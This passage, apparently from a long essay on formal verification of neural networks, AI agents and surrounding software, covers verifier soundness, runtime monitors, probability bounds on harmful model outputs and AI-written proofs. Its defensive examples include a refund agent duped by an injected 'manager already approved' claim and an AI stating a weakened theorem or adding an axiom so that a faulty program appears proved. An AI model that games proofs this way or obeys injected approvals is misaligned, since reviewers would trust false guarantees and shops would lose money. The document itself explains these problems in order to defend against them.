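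Murray solves this by requiring m > L·ε + D, where D is an upper bound on how much rounding can shift the gap for any input within distance ε. The table shows the share of test images that each network classifies correctly and the checker approves. "With measurement" means that a 64-bit run of the same network supplies part of D.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | With measurement |
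|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing images | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The new check approves nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances. It also approves nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limit because much AI hardware favours 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program he ran is unverified Python.

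According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, so most of the proofs in the two competitions described above apply to idealised networks. This probably makes little practical difference for honestly trained 32-bit networks with a comfortable margin, but it matters much more when the margin is tiny, the number format has low precision or the weights come from an untrusted source.

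Another option is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One piece tests the function x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems on average and wrong verdicts on 3%. They gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of the verdicts they did give was wrong.

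### Near misses in the competition

Rounding also makes it harder for the organisers of the main verification competition to decide whether a counterexample is real. Suppose tools are asked to check that the two-unit network from earlier never outputs more than 2 when its inputs lie between −1 and 1. This property holds, but a tool might return the input x₁ = 1.00003, which is just outside the allowed range and gives 2.00006. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so the organisers could have accepted both this counterexample and another tool's proof that the property holds.

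In 2026, Ladner and colleagues dropped the tolerance on inputs, so an input of 1.00003 would no longer count. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the requirement with no tolerance applied, the tool earns its points and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers don't use the result against another tool's proof.

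This avoids penalizing a tool for tiny differences in arithmetic, but some answers that receive full points may not be counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so the closest cases could come out differently on another machine.

### Bugs in verifiers

Unlike a counterexample, a verdict of "proved" usually comes with no evidence that anyone can check. Yet verifiers can have more than 20,000 lines of code, and researchers have repeatedly found false proofs, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

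Testing a verifier on problems with known answers can expose such bugs. The networks built from logic puzzles, for example, exposed all 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers in 2026. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made a harder test, *SoundnessBench*, by hiding counterexamples inside networks. They picked a point near the edge of the allowed inputs and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept a counterexample only if strong attack programs failed to find it, including one that used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

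The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 29 of these 206 false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for ten in one of their two settings. Both tools' errors came from a shared library's handling of average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it silently computed wrong bounds when the window moved by a different amount. Zhou and colleagues reported the bug, and the developers fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it calls an outside solver.

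Comparing verifiers would not have exposed the pooling bug, since the two tools agreed. Comparison also works badly when only one tool can solve a problem. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every query about vision transformers, and the organisers later found the results unsound. This is another reason to doubt ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026.

The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench queries. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and had one answer marked wrong, while NeuralSAT found 13 and had eight marked wrong. PyRAT and CORA had none marked wrong, but PyRAT found only seven counterexamples and CORA found none. Having no answers marked wrong on such a test is good evidence that a verifier lacks the kinds of bug the test can reveal, but the verifier may have other kinds.

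Developers can also prove parts of the verifier itself correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides a problem into smaller regions always finishes and divides the problem correctly. The proof doesn't cover the routines that analyse each region, which users can swap for others.

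### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can instead produce a proof that a much simpler program checks. Suppose the verifier has to rule out an output y of 2.5 or more for the earlier two-unit network. When both units are on, y = 2x₁, and x₁ is at most 1. For this case, the proof needs to record only the number 2. The checker multiplies x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 and gets y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

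The full proof is a tree of case splits with a list of such multipliers at the end of each branch. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker mostly walks through the tree and adds up multiples of the constraints. It doesn't need the heuristics that make the verifier fast, so it can be short enough for people to inspect or verify.

The drawback is that a proof may need an enormous number of branches, whereas a counterexample is a single input. A method that always gave short proofs would show that two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect. Producing proofs also uses a lot of memory and forces developers to switch off some of the verifier's optimisations, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*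 (2025) presents a way to remove steps that the final proof doesn't need. On average, this made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, depending on the benchmark, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

The checker has to be correct as well. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also make rounding errors, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in a language with a built-in theorem prover and proved it correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). The competition doesn't yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues hope it eventually will.

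If a proof has been checked, users don't have to trust the verifier that produced it, but they still need to know that the network in the proof is the one that runs. Engineers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and the conversion can change how the network treats, say, the edges of an image, in which case the proof is about a different network from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once in the proof assistant Lean and using that definition for running, training and verification. Lean rechecks bounds from outside verifiers. The fast code for graphics processors remains unverified, and George and colleagues say that users have to trust it.

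### Monitors and backup controllers

Even a correct proof about the right program stops applying when real conditions no longer match the environment model. Engineers can prepare for this with a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the assumed conditions still hold, and a simple backup controller that takes over when they don't. They call this arrangement for controllers the Simplex architecture. The reactor software had a similar backup.

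Suppose the cart on the level track now has a huge network that nobody can verify, with the old rule u = −0.1x as its backup. The track still ends one metre from the middle, and wind moves the cart by at most 0.05 metres per step. The monitor accepts the network's correction u only if

|x + u| + 0.05 ≤ 1.

If the monitor accepts the correction, its rule ensures that the next position is within one metre of the middle. Otherwise, the backup acts, and the next position is within 0.95 metres of the middle, by the earlier calculation. The cart therefore never leaves the track, whatever the network does. The network's size no longer matters because the proof assumes nothing about the network.

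The proof does depend on the monitor's information. If the position sensor can be wrong by up to e metres, the monitor has to use the measured position x̂ and a stricter rule:

|x̂ + u| + 0.05 + e ≤ 1.

The backup also acts on the measured position, so it can leave the cart up to 0.95 + 0.1e metres from the middle. With e = 0.1 this is 0.96 metres, which is still safe. If the sensor's error exceeds e, the guarantee no longer holds.

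Wind is a different problem because the monitor can't measure a gust until it has moved the cart. At the edge of the track, a gust that moves the cart 0.2 metres would push it off before anything could react. An engineer can leave room for this by replacing the 1 in the original rule with 0.6. The cart then stays within 0.6 metres in normal wind, and a single gust can move it up to 0.45 metres without pushing it off the track. A stronger gust, or several in a row, could still push it off.

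Real backups need similar room. At 30 metres per second, the car in the braking benchmark can't stop within 40 metres, so if its monitor detects fog only when an obstacle is that close, the backup can't prevent a crash. Some situations may also have no provably safe backup, since stopping in the middle of a motorway is dangerous too.

The hardest conditions to monitor are those without a formula, such as whether a camera image is too unfamiliar for the network. Engineers often use another learned component or a statistical test for this, and then only a probability remains:

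P(unprotected) = P(conditions outside the model) × P(monitor misses them).

If conditions fall outside the model once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 5% of these cases, the system is unprotected about once every 20,000 hours. But the 5% comes from tests on the kinds of unfamiliar images that testers thought to include, and the monitor may do much worse on others. Making the monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, the backup takes over about 36 times an hour, and most users would soon want to switch the monitor off.

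### Networks from industry

The most detailed industrial case is an airborne wildfire detection system from the Israeli company Elbit Systems. One network picks out suspicious spots in infrared images. Another compares two successive 25-by-25-pixel images of each spot and scores how likely a fire is. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified properties of the second network, which has 92,481 parameters. They added an artificial fire to each of 2,011 real background images without fires.

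One property is that making the fire up to twice as bright should never lower its score below the original. Refaeli and colleagues added a layer in front of the network to turn a single brightness value into a complete image, so the verifier, α,β-CROWN, had one input instead of 1,250. It settled every case within five minutes, proving the property in 1,134 cases and finding a brighter fire that scored lower than the original in the other 877 (44%).

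A lower score may still be above the alarm threshold, so it does not necessarily mean a missed fire. The proofs also allow some odd behaviour. The property holds even if the score starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 at one and a half times the brightness and drops to 0.6 at twice the brightness.

The other property is closer to what users care about. It has four inputs, and requires the score to stay above the alarm threshold for every horizontal and vertical position of the fire within a pixel, every brightness in a set range, and every amount of blur that manufacturing differences between sensors can cause.

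| Property | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brighter fire never scores below its starting value | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| The alarm sounds despite blur | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

With a limit of four hours per query, 62% of the blur queries had no answer. The results cover all 2,011 images, although the set-up description mentions only 1,698. On average, finding a counterexample took 44 seconds and completing a proof took more than two hours.

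Two gaps remain even where the blur proofs succeeded. The manufacturer's formula for blur was too complicated for the verifier, so the team trained a small network to approximate it. The approximation's error was below the sensor's noise in tests, but nobody has proved an upper bound on that error. The team also did not verify the network that picks out suspicious spots, and a fire that this network misses never reaches the verified network. The counterexamples were still useful. Refaeli and colleagues trace them to particular backgrounds and fire patterns and use them to guide retraining.

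Collins Aerospace gave the verification competition a set of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. These convolutional networks have roughly 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take sensor readings over time as input. The properties require, for example, that small changes in the readings have little effect on the estimate, and that stronger signs of wear don't lengthen it. In 2026, seven tools answered all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, so verification time is no longer an obstacle for them. But most of the properties concern small regions around particular readings, and none establishes that the estimate is correct.

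Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have considered using a neural network to control the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. It would run on a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer common in factories. In *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) listed properties the network should satisfy and compared several ways of checking them. They left the search for a safe network to later work.

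### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards for software mostly predate these networks. In aviation, the main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if the method is sound. Verifier bugs and rounding can undermine soundness, so they matter for certification as well as research. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The agency and Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods for learned components.

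The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which covers cars, recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four safety levels. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends formal proof only at its highest level. Both assume that engineers wrote the software to meet stated requirements, which poorly describes a trained network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, calls instead for a structured safety argument that covers the training data and the system's behaviour after release. A robustness proof can be part of that argument, but the developer must still explain why the chosen property and distance matter on the road.

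## What can be proved about language models and agents

Nobody has proved that any of the most capable language models is honest or aligned. Neither property has a formula, and these models are far larger than any network in the verification competition. Researchers have proved narrower results about small transformers, the probability of certain outputs, the actions an agent can take, and individual answers.

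### Why text is harder

Language models are transformers, which use attention to set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. As in the competition's vision transformers, attention multiplies together values that change with the input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any input makes a transformer that only reads text give a particular output. For the idealised transformers common in theoretical work, no algorithm can answer this question in every case. With fixed-width numbers, as on a real computer, an algorithm exists, but in some settings the problem is provably harder than the NP-complete one for ReLU networks.

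Text is also discrete. A pixel's value can change by 1/255, but words have no equivalent tiny change, and even a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The competition's sentence-classifier benchmark, safeNLP, avoids this problem by using a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each query covers all lists whose numbers fall within set ranges. Most of the safeNLP answers that Ladner and colleagues counted were counterexamples, and a counterexample may be a list that no sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover the separate model, which does most of the language processing.

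A language model writes a sequence of tokens, and each token becomes part of its next input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 possible responses of 32 tokens. A verifier also needs a requirement that a program can check, such as "contains none of these email addresses." "Is not harmful" doesn't qualify, because the same answer about chemistry may help a student or a poisoner.

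### Tighter bounds for small transformers

If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, two linear upper bounds hold for their product:

ab ≤ a − b + 1 and ab ≤ b − a + 1.

At a = 1 and b = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3 and the second is exact. At a = −1 and b = 1, the results are reversed. An earlier verifier always used the first bound, but any mixture of the two is also valid. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes them in proportions tuned by gradient search, much as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of its lines.

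The experiments covered classifiers with up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find how far the numbers representing one word can move before the proof fails. For six-layer models, the new method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could. The two methods differed little on one-layer models, where loose bounds cannot accumulate. A certified distance guarantees that a synonym won't change the model's result only if the synonym's numbers fall within that distance, and it doesn't cover rewriting the whole sentence.

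Attention also includes a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If each score can lie anywhere in an interval, the worst case for a weighted sum of values always occurs with every score at the top or bottom of its interval. That leaves 2^20 combinations for 20 tokens, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that only about 20 of these combinations need checking once the values are sorted. They also prove that no verifier can get a tighter bound from the intervals alone, so any improvement requires tracking how the scores depend on each other. Their tests used small image classifiers with attention.

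### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The methods so far treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Knowing what algorithm the network has learned can let a proof skip most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

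The models had learned to attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and to copy whatever they attended to. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A proof that treats attention and copying separately takes about 2^25, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that uses more of the explanation takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

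The guarantee weakens because the explanation is never complete. The weights contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each shift a score by up to 0.1. If their signs are random, the total shift is typically around 1 or less, but the proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of worst-case errors as the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models.

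One response is to use estimates instead of proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on samples. The method works for wide, untrained networks with random weights, and it does not produce bounds.

Compact proofs have been more useful as a test of explanations. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how networks with one hidden layer learn to combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from either account. Their own account led to proofs that ran three times faster than trying every input. But the proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained, so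 even a good explanation can miss a lot.

Interpretability researchers often explain one behaviour at a time by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to produce it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit matches the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. So far they have done this only for image networks. They found that circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

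The largest model in this line of work is about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified how it chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. This required removing the model's normalisation layers, replacing some attention heads with short programs and retraining a few weights. The resulting circuit has three connections, and a solver checked it on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on those prompts would be enough to check its answers, but the proof also shows that no small change to the circuit's final internal values would alter them. The proof applies only to the altered model and those prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. For the closely related task of closing brackets, no circuit with fewer than all 144 attention heads matched the model exactly.

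### Bounding the probability of a bad response

A verifier can run the model and read the probability it gives to each possible next token, without analysing the network's arithmetic. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these products to bound the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes an automatic check.

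The program BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it has found complete responses that pass the check with a total probability of 0.55, and others that fail with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.30 belongs to responses it hasn't finished, so the probability that a response passes is between 0.55 and 0.85. These limits are certain, with no sampling error, and the user can stop the program at any time.

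Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In two of the tasks, a response failed if a code analyser found an insecure pattern in it or if a classifier scored it as toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining a request from a safety benchmark with instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. The researchers called a prompt risky if P was provably below 0.9 and safe if it was provably at least 0.9.

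| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. With the same budget, sampling proved only 34 toxicity prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with BEAVER's 279, partly because drawing the same response twice doesn't tighten the bounds.

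A prompt counts as "safe" here even if it produces a bad response one time in ten. The toxicity check is a neural network, so the proof is about what that classifier would flag. The main restriction is response length, which was capped at 32 tokens in these two tasks. If a model gives each token it picks a probability of 0.9, a particular 32-token response has a probability of about 3%, but a particular 500-token response has a probability of about 10^−23. At that length, the probability is spread over so many responses that no search could cover a useful share of it.

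In the third task, a response failed if it contained one of 3,294 leaked email addresses. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the prompts at random from a larger set, so they could also infer, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in that set are risky for every model tested.

The study also examined two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. This is a problem for anyone who judges such a model by its reasoning.

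Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses directly, using patterns in the model's internal activations as a guide. The program adds up the probabilities of only the harmful responses it finds, so a bad guide wastes time but can't make the result false. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, so it can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. In their experiments, the bound was often positive where sampling had found no harmful responses, though it was sometimes far below one in a billion. A positive bound alone means little, since a language model normally gives every possible response some probability.

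Sampling remains the practical choice for long responses. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, others have used it to certify limits on bias, on risks in multi-turn conversations and on agents' choice of tools. As with the reactor software, a series of tests without failures does not rule out rare ones. After 3,000 harmless responses to a prompt, a million users who sent the same prompt could still get about a thousand harmful responses.

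### Checking each action against a policy

An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by sending emails or making payments. Engineers can place a gate between the model and that software, which works like a shield and blocks any action that breaks a written policy. Amazon's open-source language Cedar is one way to write such policies. A proof that the gate enforces the policy doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for a model of any size.

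Suppose a shop's agent may refund at most 100 euros without a manager's approval. The simplest rule allows a refund of a euros only if

a ≤ 100 or approved.

A solver can search the whole policy for a refund that is above 100 euros, unapproved and still allowed. If another team has added a rule that permits refunds for damaged goods, the solver might find an unapproved refund of 101 euros for a broken lamp. Once someone has fixed the policy, the solver can prove that no such case remains.

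The agent could still pay 90 euros three times for the same order. To prevent this, let T be the total of unapproved refunds already paid on the order, and allow a new one only if

T + a ≤ 100.

T starts at 0, and no unapproved refund can take it above 100, so by induction it never exceeds 100. But the agent could enter a refund of −50 euros, which lowers T to −50, and then pay out 150 at once. The rule must therefore also require a > 0. The gate must also handle requests one at a time, or two refunds of 60 euros could both pass while T is still 0.

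With these repairs, the theorem is that no order receives more than 100 euros in unapproved refunds through this gate. It holds even if an attacker controls the model, provided that the gate's software is correct and the approval comes from a record the agent can't change. If the agent fills in the approval itself, a customer might get a larger refund just by writing "your manager has already approved this". The theorem doesn't cover vouchers that the agent issues through another system, and it doesn't rule out a 90-euro refund to someone who never bought anything.

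Someone also had to turn the shop's handbook into logic. The rule "Refunds over 100 euros need approval" could apply to each item, each order or each customer. A solver can find cases where two readings differ, such as an order with two 60-euro items, but a person has to say which reading the shop meant.

Checking what an agent writes requires a second translation, repeated for every message. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a language model to translate a chatbot's answer into logical statements, which a solver compares with a formal policy. If the chatbot writes "we'll return your 140 euros today", the translation should record a promise to return 140 euros without approval. If it records 40 euros, or misses the promise, the solver reasons correctly about the wrong statement. A payment request avoids this problem because the amount is already a number in a labelled field, so a gate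 on actions gives a much firmer guarantee than a check on prose.

Constrained decoding enforces rules while the model generates text. At each step, a program removes every token that could not lead to a permitted output. *Provably reliable machine learning systems* (Ugare, 2025) develops such methods for rules about form and meaning. In the shop, they could force every refund request to contain a positive number no greater than 100, but they could not ensure that this number is the amount the customer is owed.

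### Models that prove each answer

For some questions, a model can supply a proof along with its answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

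A short program, the verifier, checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer always fails. For example, 3 divides both numbers, but no sum of this form equals 3 because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
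|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier rejects wrong answers for every pair of numbers, even from a model built to deceive it. The percentages are averages over random pairs, so the model isn't guaranteed to be able to prove its answer to a particular question. When it fails, the user gets no proof but isn't misled.

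In theory, a verifier that queries the model over several rounds can check a very wide class of mathematical claims. But somebody has to write a verifier for each kind of question, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each task. Nobody knows how to write a verifier that checks whether medical advice is good, because that would require a formal definition of good advice.

If a person or another language model does the checking instead, the guarantee is weaker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that its authors' earlier guarantees for human checkers assumed an idealised human. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones. The paper therefore claims no formal guarantee and measures only how well the checker's verdicts separate reliable answers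 from unreliable ones.

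## Verifying the software and hardware around the model

The theorem about the shop's refunds holds only if the gate's program is correct. A model also depends on the server program that loads its weights, the operating system underneath and the chips that do the arithmetic. Engineers build each of these to do a specific job, so the methods for proving ordinary programs correct apply to them, and most of these proofs don't get harder as the model grows. For decades the main obstacle was cost, which fell sharply in 2026 as AI systems began to write such proofs on a large scale.

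### How a proof assistant checks a program

Suppose a server copies each incoming message, one byte at a time, into an area of memory with room for 64 bytes, at positions 0 to 63. A message of n bytes fills positions 0 to n − 1, so a 65-byte message overwrites whatever the program keeps next to that area. Attackers have used this kind of mistake for decades to take over computers. The requirement is:

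for every message, every position i that the program writes to satisfies i < 64.

If the program rejects messages longer than 64 bytes before copying, the proof is short. The loop guarantees i < n and the length check guarantees n ≤ 64, so i < 64.

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules and from earlier results. If the server has no length check, an AI system can still write something that looks like a proof, but the proof has to use n ≤ 64 at some point. Nothing in the program supports that step, so the kernel rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because a model that hallucinates a proof only has to try again. He thinks it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the kernel. That is a little too strong, given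 the soundness bug in Rocq that the funding essay reported.

If the AI system also writes the theorem, it might state that every write stays inside the area for every message *of at most 64 bytes*. This is true even without the length check, so the kernel accepts the proof, but an attacker can still send 65 bytes.

A theorem can also depend on axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. With the axiom "every message has at most 64 bytes", the original theorem becomes provable for the faulty server. Reviewers therefore have to read the axioms and definitions as well as the theorem. A review by the Ethereum Foundation does this for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The announcement of SP1's verification lists both standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel, and assumptions specific to SP1, including the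 correctness of certain lookup tables and the consistency of its memory.

### What proofs used to cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart and controls what each can access. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that its C code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or fewer than two lines of C per person per working day. Langley (2026) adds in *We have proof automation now* that the team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code.

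At that price, it made sense to verify one small part and use it to contain the rest. The DARPA programme that protected the quadcopter, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), did this on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Engineers used seL4 to separate the mission computer's critical software from a Linux system that handled the camera. Linux has millions of lines of code, and nobody had verified it. DARPA's professional attackers started with full control of the Linux system but couldn't get out of it.

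The original seL4 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly into machine instructions. One remedy is to verify the compiler too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, among the first major successes of software verification. Another remedy is to prove properties of the machine instructions directly. This makes the proofs much longer, but length matters less when AI systems write them.

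### Turning tests into theorems

The 123 libraries that Claude verified in October 2026 came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library and records whether anything crashes. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, turned these tests into theorems of the form:

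for every input d under 64 megabytes, test(d) exits normally.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check programmers put in the code), as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. The 239 entry points are where the tests call the libraries. There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 megabytes, so fuzzing could never cover a noticeable share of them.

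This approach avoided most of the work of writing specifications. The fuzz tests already contained working examples of how to call each library, and "doesn't crash" is a reasonable requirement for all the libraries.

The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A person would hardly write or read a proof that long. But as Langley points out, the contents of a proof hardly matter once its statement is right. The exceptions he mentions are that people may have to repair a proof when the code changes, and that a badly built one can use up the checker's memory.

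A library that can crash cannot be proved crash-free, so attempting the proof can expose the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude had to repair some libraries before proving anything about them, so those theorems apply to the repaired versions.

The guarantee covers only single-threaded test programs, so it doesn't rule out errors that occur when several threads share data, or errors in functions that the tests never call. Even a library that returned an empty result for every file would satisfy it. The project went further in at least one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard, RFC 1950.

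Anthropic also acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger standard C library than the one in the proofs. The theorems don't apply there because the instructions are different from those in the proofs, although bug fixes in the source code help everyone.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder the common set-up is. While starting, glibc uses a routine of 316 instructions and 45 jumps to compare pieces of text. The equivalent routine in the Anthropic set-up has 14 instructions and four jumps. Leip's team proved in Lean that every run of one x86 program that gets through start-up ends in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, and it assumes the same processor as in the team's test machine and no outside interference.

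### Proving that messages stay secret

A program can run without crashing and still reveal its users' secrets. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a secrecy proof for code from the messaging app Signal.

Signal changes its encryption keys constantly. In simplified form, each message has its own key, and a one-way function H computes the next key from the current one:

kₜ₊₁ = H(kₜ).

Someone who steals k₁₀ can't work backwards to k₉, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. The thief can still compute k₁₁, so the two phones regularly mix in fresh random secrets to stop the thief from computing later keys (post-compromise security). Even if this design is perfect, the app can still be unsafe. For example, if the program doesn't erase k₉ from memory, a thief can read the old message.

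In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) therefore connected the protocol's guarantees to the unmodified machine code of libsignal, Signal's reference implementation. One AI agent wrote specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents searched for proofs. Their system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The proofs cover forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication and the secrecy of the handshake that starts a conversation.

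The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and a description of how the processor's instructions behave. At one line per second, reading the proofs would take 226 eight-hour days, and reading the trusted lines would take about seven hours. Judging whether the trusted lines are right takes much longer, but a small team could do it.

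A German news article, also titled *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), reports that the work took four weeks and that the system referred only about 1% of the code to people for review. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each faulty version insecure. This is a useful but small test of the specification, because one that was too weak would have let the faulty versions pass.

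The verified program is a test harness for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It does not cover group chats, for example. The proofs also assume, as all proofs of this kind do, that the underlying cryptography is hard to break.

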